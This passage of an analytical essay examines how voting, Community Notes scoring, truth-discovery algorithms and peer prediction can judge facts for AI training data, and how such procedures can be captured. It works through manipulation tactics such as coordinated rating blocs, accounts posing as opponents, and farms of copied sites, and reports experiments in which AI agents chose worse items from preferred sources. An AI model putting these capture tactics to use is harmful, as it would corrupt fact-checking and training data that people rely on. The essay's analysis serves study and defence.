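If 101 annotators vote on whether a web page gives the right year for a bridge, and each is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 20 of them are replaced by a bloc that always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only about a third of the time, because a correct majority needs 51 votes and the other 81 annotators cast an average of only 48.6 correct ones.

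| Size of the bloc, out of 101 | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 17 | 49% |
| 20 | 34% |
| 30 | 3% |

A bloc can be small because everyone else's mistakes partly cancel out while its own votes all point the same way. If the bloc makes up a share s of the voters, the correct answer can expect a majority only when (1 − s)p > 1/2, or

s < 1 − 1/(2p)

For p = 0.6, the limit on the share of bloc voters is about 17%. Above that, a larger group with the same share of bloc voters is even more likely to be wrong. For p = 0.9 the limit is 44%, so better-informed voters are a much better defence than more voters. Where anyone can open an account, the easiest attack is to open enough accounts to exceed the limit.

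Voters can also make the same mistakes without colluding. *Jury Theorems* points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but does not make their votes independent, because they may share evidence, concepts and methods. Suppose that annotators find good evidence for 80% of questions, and each is right 70% of the time on those. For the other 20%, the top search result is misleading, and each is right only 20% of the time. Each annotator is then right 60% of the time overall. In a large group, the majority is nearly always right on the first kind of question and wrong on the second, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding more annotators will not improve on that.

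For this reason, the entry rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible but defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better. The problem is probably worse for panels of language models, which were trained on much of the same web text. Six models that agree may provide far less evidence than six independent opinions would.

### Votes on connected questions

Applying a rule often means answering several questions, and the majority's answers can contradict each other. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts with the example of three judges who must find a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The same problem could affect three reviewers who must remove a page only if it is both false and harmful.

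| | False? | Harmful? | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but a majority finds the page false, a majority finds it harmful, and a majority votes to keep it. The page is removed if reviewers vote separately on whether it is false and whether it is harmful, but it stays if they vote only on removal. Whoever picks the voting method therefore decides what happens to this page, perhaps without having an opinion about it.

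List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They proved that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can accept every combination of rational individual judgments, treat all members alike, treat all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of collective judgments.

Reviewers can also exploit the links between questions by voting dishonestly. Reviewer 3 thinks the page is harmful but true, so wants to keep it. If the reviewers vote on the two reasons and Reviewer 3 votes honestly, the page is removed. If Reviewer 3 instead votes that it is harmless, the majority calls it harmless and it stays.

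*Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows how hard this is to prevent. It considers rules that accept every combination of rational judgments, always give a complete and consistent result, and allow each open question to go either way. When the questions are linked as they are here, the only such rule that nobody can manipulate is a dictatorship, in which one member's judgments always become the group's. Other members then can't change the result by misreporting their judgments, but an outsider can capture the procedure by winning over just one person.

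One way to avoid contradictory collective answers is to leave some questions unanswered. The reviewers could vote only on removal and give no collective reasons, or they could require a large majority for every statement. By Dietrich and List's formula, 101 reviewers voting on these questions, including the rule that connects them, would need at least 76 votes to accept a statement. Many statements would then remain undecided, but a dataset can label a page "unclear", whereas a court has to decide whether a defendant is liable.

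Dietrich and List also distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a vote from the motive to do so. An oil company's owner may believe that carbon dioxide warms the planet and still want an official panel to decide that it doesn't, because the decision affects the company's taxes. People who only want the group to reach what they believe is the truth have less reason to lie. A procedure that works well among annotators with no stake in the result may therefore fail once a government or company cares about it.

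### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Members of a voting bloc agree with each other more than with anyone else, and software can detect that pattern. In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context. Others rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system gives agreement more weight when it comes from people who usually disagree, and X shows a note to everyone if it scores well enough. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems.

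Twitter, as X was then called, started the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", which a coordinated group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The term μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful. The rater term i_u measures how lenient the rater is, and the note term i_n measures how helpful the note is. The last two factors place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, which represents people's tendency to like notes that suit their views.

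Nobody tells the program which users are on the left or right. It works out all these values from past ratings by minimising

Σ (r − r̂)² + 0.15(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²)

The first part is the prediction error, and the rest penalises large values. Because the penalty on the first three terms is five times as heavy, the program uses viewpoint to explain as much as it can before it raises the note's helpfulness score, i_n. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if i_n was at least 0.40.

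A simplified case shows how this differs from counting votes. If every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1 and the same leniency, and we ignore the penalties, the best value of i_n is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus μ. The table uses a μ of 0.17, which Truong, Wu and colleagues got by running the program on X's data (*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, 2025).

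| | Helpful ratings from side A | Helpful ratings from side B | Overall approval | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74% | (0.90 + 0.10)/2 − 0.17 = 0.33 | No |
| Second note | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 65% | (0.70 + 0.60)/2 − 0.17 = 0.48 | Yes |

The first note has more support overall, but nearly all of it comes from one side. A thousand more raters from side A with the same approval rate would not change its score. However, four more accounts that the program places on side B could get the note shown by rating it helpful, because side B's approval would rise to 6 of 24, or 25%, and the score to 0.405.

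The easiest attack is to pretend to be an opponent. An account can join the opposing side by rating other notes as that side does, and X publishes the ratings, so an attacker can see what to imitate. The program ignores raters who match the provisional results less than 66% of the time, but an attacker can pass this check by rating most notes honestly. The check may also exclude honest people whose views are unusual.

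Even with honest raters, the method measures agreement, not truth. It assumes that people who usually disagree will seldom approve of the same false note, and that enough of them will approve of a true one. It could therefore pass a falsehood that both sides believe or reject a well-sourced correction that one side hates.

### How well Community Notes works

Most published notes about COVID-19 and vaccines seem to be accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on these subjects entirely accurate. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a note that the program had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Wojcik and colleagues worked for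 Twitter, but the result is encouraging because many Republicans distrust professional fact-checkers.

Coverage is much worse. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of notes proposed from January 2021 to January 2025 were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most people who will see a post have already seen it. In another study they cite, users were never shown the accurate note on 74% of the misleading posts that had one.

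Coverage seems poor on elections too. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), NewsGuard found that the system had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the 2026 US midterms, including some that Musk had promoted. The formula is likely to work poorly here because the two sides agree least about elections. Some of the posts may also have had no good note to rate.

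To measure the risk of manipulation, Truong and colleagues ran X's published program on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. Even when every rater was honest, the program often left 40% or more of the helpful notes unpublished. They then added coordinated raters who marked down every helpful note that favoured one side. When these made up about 20% of raters, none of that side's helpful notes appeared, while the other side's were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by viewpoint, 5% could be nearly enough to block all of that side's helpful notes. The program's check on raters stopped working because it compares them with the consensus, which the attackers had shifted.

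About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, so 5% would be about 58,000 accounts. That many would be hard for a party activist to assemble, though perhaps not for a state. A campaign targeting a few posts would need far fewer accounts, since about ten ratings can be enough to publish a note.

A campaign to hide Community Notes seems to have taken place in Britain. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* links a coordinated network to an unusual drop in visible notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. Indicator could not establish who ran the network, which helped hide corrections to the posts without needing to write anything false.

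### When the platform's own AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has allowed AI programs to propose notes, which people still rate. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for the company that runs X, report that the number of helpful notes per day has since risen by 86%. The company's own program, the Community Writer, proposed 41% of all notes in June 2026 and wrote 52% of those that raters found helpful. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the program proposed its note first 60% of the time.

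In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. Revision generally improved the notes, especially when contributors challenged a draft's main claim. But these collaborative notes have so far reached helpful status less often than notes written only by people or only by AI. De and colleagues think a shortage of raters is a major reason. They also found that collaborative notes mostly appeared on posts with no other notes, which may be harder cases.

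Human raters still decide which notes appear, which limits X's power, but they can choose only among the notes proposed. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that the six AI writers that dominate the system all belong to X. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed one. If X's program began to avoid posts by the company's owner, people could still write notes about them, but more slowly and in smaller numbers. Nobody has shown that the program does this, and X has published its code and prompts, which makes such a change easier to detect.

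The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, after as few as three ratings if its confidence is high enough. Early deletion saves volunteers' time, but it might let a few hostile accounts remove a note before most raters have seen it. Miller and colleagues do not report testing for this risk.

### Scoring websites by their facts

Rating notes takes people, and a web corpus has billions of pages. Truth-discovery algorithms use the websites themselves as voters. They start from two ideas that depend on each other: a claim is more likely to be true if reliable sites make it, and a site is more reliable if its claims are likely to be true. The program gives every site the same trust at first, scores the claims, uses those scores to update the trust, and repeats. In a simple version,

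support for a claim = trust of the sites that make it ÷ trust of all sites that answer the question

trust in a site = average support for its claims

Giving more weight to sites that seem accurate on other subjects can work better than a simple vote when sites make their mistakes independently, but it can fail when sites copy the same error. For example, if three independent sites correctly date a bridge to 1932 and five others repeat a press release that gives 1935, the method may choose 1935.

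| Round | Support for 1932 | Support for 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

The program treats the copies' agreement as evidence that they are reliable and so gives them more weight. In practice, the three correct sites might have earned trust on other questions, but the copies can do that too. An attacker could fill a hundred new sites with accurate facts from an encyclopedia and add the same false claim to each. This is probably the easiest attack because the sites are cheap to build. State-coordinated media can have the same effect without any such plan, because many outlets print the same text.

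In 2015 Dong and colleagues at Google described a system of this kind called Knowledge-Based Trust. Programs extracted facts from web pages as a subject, a property and a value, such as a person, "nationality" and a country. The programs often misread pages, so the system separately estimated the probability that a page made a claim and the probability that the claim was true. A page that gave the right nationality would therefore not be rated less trustworthy just because a program had misread it. The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

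The scores measured something different from popularity. Some gossip sites had many incoming links but low trust scores. The method assumes that each question has one right value, which works for a birthplace but not for the causes of a war or the legal status of Crimea. The researchers left detecting copied sites at web scale for future work.

Shared errors can reveal copying. Two sites that both give the correct year may have found it independently, but two sites that share several unusual mistakes probably have a common source. A program can look for such shared errors and count the sites that have them as roughly one source. This follows from Goldman's point about experts who repeat each other. The method works less well if the attacker's sites share only one false claim, since an honest misunderstanding would also produce a single shared error.

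### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

All these methods can fail when the majority is wrong and only a few people know better. In 2004, Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to find those people, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. It is one of a family of methods called peer prediction, which score each person's answers by comparing them with other people's, so nobody needs to know the truth in advance.

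Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Someone who gives answer k scores

ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + α Σ x_j ln(y_j / x_j)

where x_k is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. In the second part, which covers every possible answer j, y_j is the person's own prediction, and α sets how much predictions count. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and the second rewards good predictions.

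For example, suppose 100 people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 60 say yes and predict that 85% of the others will too. The 40 who say no realise that the mistake is common, and predict that 70% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 79% for yes and 20% for no. "Yes" scores ln(0.60/0.79), or about −0.27, and "no" scores ln(0.40/0.20), or about 0.70. The minority's answer is surprisingly common, and in this case it is correct.

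Prelec proved that honest answers give the best expected score if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and people start from shared assumptions and treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Roughly, people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do, so they should expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts. An honest group can still be wrong if nobody in it knows the answer.

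The guarantee does not cover people who collude. If 15 newcomers join the 100, all answer yes, and all predict that only 1% will say yes, they lower the average prediction for "yes" to 45%. "Yes" then scores 0.38 and "no" 0.35, so the wrong answer wins. A simple vote would also have chosen "yes", which was already ahead, so colluders making up 13% of the respondents have removed the method's one advantage over it.

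Each member of the bloc loses about 2.4 points for their absurd predictions if α is 1. That loss would deter annotators who want the reward, but not a government that wants the bloc's answer to win. A designer could ignore extreme predictions, and the bloc would then have to recruit more people or make less extreme predictions.

### Which methods developers have used on training data

Reddit votes have already helped to choose pretraining text, through the filters used for GPT-3 and DataComp-LM. OpenAI required a post to have at least three karma, which anyone with a few spare accounts could easily supply.

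At least one company has used cross-group agreement in post-training. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that raters' feedback should help AI systems learn to write better notes. The Community Writer now uses a version of Grok that the company post-trained on Community Notes data, along with another version that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. Both are specialised models, and Miller and colleagues do not report using the ratings to choose a general training corpus. Other developers would find that hard to try, because X forbids them to train foundation models on its content.

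As far as published accounts show, source scoring has not moved beyond research. Google calculated trust scores for web pages, but no developer seems to have described using them to select a training corpus. Researchers have suggested peer prediction for paying annotators and training models, but no developer appears to have used it to choose the text for a major model. Dietrich and List's results are mathematics about voting rules, and nobody could use them directly to filter a corpus.

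Voting, cross-group agreement and peer prediction are practical mainly for the smaller datasets used in post-training, or for a few disputed sources, partly because they need so many human ratings. Collecting ten ratings for one claim on each of the roughly three billion web pages in Olmo 3's final mixture would take 30 billion ratings, about 225 times as many as Community Notes had collected by June 2025. Truth discovery can score billions of pages because programs do all the reading, but that also makes it the easiest of these methods to fool with machine-generated pages.

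## Whether any procedure can be proof against capture

Formulas for combining votes or scoring websites need no administrators, but someone still has to decide who may vote, which sites to include and what to ask. One can therefore argue that no procedure for judging truth can be completely safe from capture.

### The regress argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Every procedure for judging text needs someone to choose its judges, its inputs, its agenda and its rules.
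2. An interested party can capture any of these choices.
3. Anyone who guards these choices also follows a procedure, and someone has to make the same four choices for it.
4. The chain of guards has to stop somewhere, so at least one choice has no guard.

If all four are true, no procedure is proof against capture.

It is hard to find a procedure in which no one makes these choices. A lottery can pick judges at random, but someone has to decide who is eligible. A developer who refuses to judge and keeps every page in effect lets the most prolific publishers decide.

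A party could in principle capture any choice, but some are harder to capture than others. Bribing the one volunteer who maintains a blocklist might be cheap, whereas passing off a false transcript of a televised speech as correct would require control of every recording, including those that viewers made at home.

Checking a choice is also often easier than making it. Investigators may need months to find out whether soldiers killed forty villagers, but a program can compare two copies of the corpus to check that a developer removed only the reports listed in its log. Someone still has to choose the program, and that choice needs checking too, but each further checker has less room to favour anyone.

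In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) disputed the idea that guards must form an endless chain, each watched by another. Three guards can watch each other in a circle. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", are honest and powerful enough to restrain others. Even selfish officials may help, as in an agency he described where staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials set up a sting operation that advanced their own careers.

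These examples show that guarding can work, which is all Hurwicz claimed. The circle works only if each guard makes the next one behave, and all three could share a bribe. Voters may be weaker guards of training data than of public money, because some of what they know about a disputed subject may come from models trained on the captured text.

The argument therefore survives in its literal form: someone could capture any procedure. It does not follow that someone will. Safe makers accept that a thief with enough time can open any safe, and they rate their products by how many minutes they resist an attack with tools. We can judge procedures in a similar way. If a party gains b a month from capture, the capture lasts t months, and it costs C to achieve, capture pays only when

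b × t > C

Suppose a ministry values kinder answers from chatbots at $100,000 a month, and capturing a review panel would cost it $2 million. Capture pays if it lasts more than 20 months. If a lottery replaces the whole panel every year, the ministry gains only $1.2 million before it has to capture a new one. Some governments will value kinder answers at more than $2 million a year, and annual replacement won't deter them.

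An editor can correct an encyclopedia article in a minute, but a model trained on the old version keeps what it learned until the developer retrains or retires it.

### Making capture costly, visible and reversible

Publishing a filter and a log of what it removed makes capture easier to see. If the log gives each page's address and the rule that removed it, a newspaper can look up its own articles, and a researcher can compare removal rates for two parties' websites. For Olmo 3, such a log would have about 250 billion entries, so people would have to search or sample it. Publication also helps propagandists write text that passes the filter. A log can't show pages that nobody collected or that censors stopped people from writing.

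An outside auditor can check whether the developer's account is true. One useful test, which doesn't require the auditor to judge the facts, is to write pairs of documents that differ only in which government they accuse and run them through the filter. If the filter keeps 450 of 500 accusations against one government and 300 of 500 against another, the developer needs to explain the difference. Audits often fail because the developer picks and pays the auditor, who wants to be hired again. If a regulator assigns auditors instead, whoever controls the regulator has some control over the audits.

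An appeal can correct a bad decision without replacing the people who made it. Publishers can appeal only if they know about the removal, so appeals depend on the log. Appeals also favour people with time and lawyers, so a ministry can contest every removal while the owner of a small history site probably won't contest any. If an appeal succeeds after training has finished, the page can't be included until the next model is trained.

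An expiry date, like the one on the White House budget office's memo, ends a captured rule unless its supporters can win again. It also ends good rules, so a party that lost the first time can wait and try again. Officials may also renew a rule without reading it. Expiry seems to suit blocklists especially well, since a site that published propaganda in 2022 may have a new owner now.

Having different people write and apply the rules makes it harder to draft a rule just to remove a particular document. This separation offers little protection when a rule is as vague as "mainstream perception". It also fails if one body appoints both groups, or if companies help write the tests and then run them on themselves, as they do under China's standards.

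Rival corpora can preserve what one curator deletes, and researchers can compare the models trained on them. But these corpora may be less independent than they look, because many start from Common Crawl and so share its gaps and its state-coordinated articles. Few organisations can also afford to train a large model on even one of them.

### The institutions proposed in *Truthful AI*

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) described how several of these safeguards might work together. They wanted AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should be able to recognise as too likely to be false. Certifiers would test a system before release, and adjudicators would judge individual challenged statements.

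A full inquiry into every challenged statement would cost too much, so cheap software would handle most cases by predicting the result of a full inquiry. In the few cases that went further, experts or a jury of randomly chosen people could study the question at length and publish their reasons. The developer could present evidence. Adjudicators would treat many rulings as provisional and could reverse a penalty if the statement turned out to be true.

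The proposal is mainly about what models say, but it also covers training data. Evans and colleagues suggested giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers and legal texts, and adding text annotated with judgments of its truth. If developers used the adjudicators' rulings as annotations, anyone who captured the adjudicators would also influence the next model's training data.

They warned that in a politicised field, someone might appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI. Later judges might follow those rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems that the same body had already approved, so the bias could outlast the people who introduced it. Captured certifiers might also demand "brainwashed" systems. To reduce these risks, they wanted rulings to rest more on evidence than on precedent, and models to be free to state almost any opinion with suitable caveats. For example, a model could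 say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

Evans and colleagues saw advantages both in having one evaluation body and in having several. Suppose that an interested party has a 10% chance of capturing each body, and that its attempts succeed or fail independently.

| The party captures | With one body | With three bodies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10% | 27% |
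| A majority | 10% | 2.8% |
| All of them | 10% | 0.1% |

Three bodies are safer than one if a developer needs approval from two of them, but more dangerous if any one approval is enough, because a developer with something to hide can apply to the captured one. The bodies' independence from each other also matters. If there is a further 5% chance that one government takes over all three at once, the chance that it controls them all rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

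Another suggestion was to decentralise evaluation, perhaps on the model of Wikipedia, because dispersed and anonymous people are harder to capture. But a few administrators on Croatian Wikipedia could block everyone else, which is a reason for caution.

Later proposals differ on who should decide. In 2024, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for a legal duty on AI providers to reduce careless falsehoods through open and democratic processes. US procurement policy gives the decision to the agency buying the model, so the same agency both certifies and adjudicates. This arrangement is simple to run but offers little protection on questions about the government itself.

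### Labelling text by source instead of deleting it

A developer can keep someone else's web page and attach a label that gives its source, though it can't add a caveat to the page itself. A later curator can correct a wrong label more easily than recover a deleted page. Labelling is useful only if models learn to treat labelled sources differently.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that language models can learn to favour more reliable sources. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on questions about those aliases, along with statements saying whom each alias stood for. Each statement carried one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always matched the answers to the questions, and statements with the other never did. When the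 researchers then gave the model statements about new aliases, without any questions, it absorbed more from those with the reliable tag.

The difference was small, and the model also partly learned the unreliable statements. In one test it did better with a tag it had not been trained on than with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. "Reliable" here meant consistent with the rest of the training data, so a government that controls most of the text on a subject could look like a reliable source on it.

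Most work on labels in pretraining has aimed to save computing power. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, matched the average test score of one trained normally on 240 billion. It scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2% for normal training on the same amount of text and 37.8% on the larger amount. Each figure comes from a single training run.

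Meaningless codes worked just as well as the real domains, so the labels seem to help by marking which pages belong together, even without a famous name. Labels also make a model easier to steer. On a common-sense test, the model scored 60.9% when a trivia site's address came before the question and 53.6% when the address was 4chan's. Invented addresses also steered the model. An operator might use a state broadcaster's address to get answers in that broadcaster's style.

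Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, did not reproduce the gain from the two-stage method, perhaps because they used different data and tests. In their own version, full page addresses did help, and a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained normally on 100 billion. But the benefit appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples, and it disappeared when they added a quality score to the address.

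Short prompts may be a general weakness of the method. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained models on artificial languages and had them complete sentences without labels. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical sentence 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. Given 50 symbols, the two models succeeded 83% and 82% of the time, respectively. Real languages offer many more clues, but people often ask chatbots short questions.

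Quality scores can help if they are precise enough. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that scores given in tenths instead of whole grades sped up training as much as URLs did. The scores came from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, so whoever chose the model it learned from and wrote that model's instructions also shaped the labels.

None of these experiments tested whether labels make a model less likely to repeat propaganda. Repeating the Llama experiment of Waight and colleagues with two copies of the model could test this. Both copies would train on the same 6,400 state media documents, but labels naming the government behind the documents would appear in only one copy's training data. If that copy's answers shifted less, that would be a good reason to keep such text.

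### What models do with a source's name

Finished models responded strongly to source names in experiments reported in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026). When 13 models saw conflicting information attributed to different kinds of source, 11 preferred both governments and newspapers to social media users and other individuals. This preference is sensible when the question is a tax rate, but it could be a serious mistake when a villager contradicts a government about a massacre.

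*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on items with the same content but different source names. Several models strongly preferred certain sources, and telling them to ignore the source had little effect. The preferences also depended on how the source's name was written. One small OpenAI model chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X. An impostor with a convincing name might therefore gain some of the trust that a real organisation has earned.

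Source labels can even outweigh content. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents choosing things such as products, hotels and papers to cite. When a worse item came from a preferred source and a better one from a disfavoured source, the agents chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. Relabelling an item with a preferred source made agents choose it more often. Anyone who can change labels may therefore be able to change what agents choose without deleting or rewriting any text.

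A possible defence is to limit what a source's reliability label may affect. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) proposes that the evidence alone should decide whether a model judges a claim true, while the label should affect only the model's confidence and whether it looks for more evidence. When the researchers swapped "high" and "low" reliability labels on the same evidence, confidence and searching followed this rule in 49 of 50 comparisons. If a model's verdicts also followed it, a captured label could waste time or create false confidence, but could not make the model judge a true claim false.

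It matters a great deal who assigns the labels. Anyone can check a page's address and crawl date, but state-written news often appears on other sites, where the address doesn't show its origin. A reliability rating needs a judge, so the question of who decides comes up again. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for whether models can ignore dubious sources, acknowledges that trustworthiness is subjective and depends on context, but scoring a model still required sorting sources into categories first.

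Developers would do better to label training data with facts about its origin than to give it a single trust score. A label could name the publisher and its owner, give the date, and note whether people there could go to prison for disagreeing. Someone must choose which facts to include, but critics can check each one separately, and developers can weigh them differently.

### Mill, Arendt and Estlund on fallible judges

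John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion assume they cannot be wrong. He accepted the objection that everyone has to act on their best judgment, but he thought we are entitled to rely on an opinion only because others have been free to refute it, so our confidence can't justify taking that freedom away. On this view, a developer may leave a page out of today's corpus, but should keep it where someone could use it to show the decision was wrong.

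Filtering training data does not silence anyone in Mill's sense, because writers can still publish what the filter excludes. It comes closer to silencing them if most people learn about a subject from a few models with similar filters.

In *Truth and Politics*, Arendt (1967) was more concerned with facts than opinions. She thought freedom of opinion means little if people cannot establish what happened, and that past events are easy to lose because only records and witnesses preserve them. In a story she retold, the French statesman Georges Clemenceau did not know what historians would say about the causes of the First World War, but was sure they would not say that Belgium invaded Germany. Arendt argued that they could, if someone had enough power over the records. Keeping copies of a corpus in several countries makes such power harder to get.

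Arendt also valued institutions that politicians need but do not control, such as courts and universities. The Hannah Arendt Center (2022) quotes her remark that politics has a stake in "men and institutions over which it has no power". A university archive that controls its own money and appointments could hold text removed from training data and publish the logs. Such an archive depends on a government's willingness to limit itself, and a later government may cut the funding.

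David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives a reason to accept a procedure that sometimes gets things wrong. People normally have a duty to respect a jury's verdict because trials tend to reach the right answer, though some verdicts are mistaken. Estlund argues that democratic decisions have authority for a similar reason. The procedure must do better than chance, and people of every reasonable point of view must be able to accept that it does. Those who lose must comply but need not believe the decision was correct.

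For training data, Estlund's view suggests recording that a panel removed a page, without marking the page "false" for that reason alone. It also gives people grounds to stop deferring to a captured panel, which may no longer tend to be right. They could test whether it does by including questions whose answers will become known later. But somebody has to decide which points of view count as reasonable, and Estlund's view leaves that difficult choice open.

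### When to trust experts anyway

Many doctors and scientists would object that protecting plurality also protects falsehood. For decades, tobacco companies paid for research that made the link between smoking and cancer look uncertain. Rival corpora would have preserved that research, and source labels might have credited it to a respectable-sounding institute. The companies would also have had the money to keep appealing. Someone who asks a chatbot for the safe dose of a drug needs the right number, and could die if the chatbot presents a wrong one as another valid view.

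Suppose an expert body is right 98% of the time, but only 50% of the time if someone has captured it. An open procedure with many participants is right 85% of the time. If the chance of capture is c, the expert body's expected accuracy is

0.98 × (1 − c) + 0.50 × c

With a 5% chance of capture, the expert body's expected accuracy is 95.6%, compared with 85% for the open procedure. The expert body remains the better choice until the chance of capture reaches about 27%. A developer who rejects expert authority because capture is possible would often end up with more errors.

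Honest experts make scattered mistakes, while a captured body errs on the questions its captor cares about, and always in the same direction. Average accuracy doesn't reflect this difference, so the open procedure could be safer even when the chance of expert capture is lower than a comparison of average accuracy would require.

The best choice therefore depends on the subject. The Hannah Arendt Center (2019) reads Arendt as wanting to keep experts' claims separate from politics, which is much easier with drug doses than with deaths in a recent war. A developer can reasonably rely on a medical regulator for doses, check the regulator's record, and delete text that contradicts its guidance. Governments involved in a war have strong reasons to control whoever counts the dead, so the developer should keep the competing counts, label who made each one, and let outsiders see what it removed.
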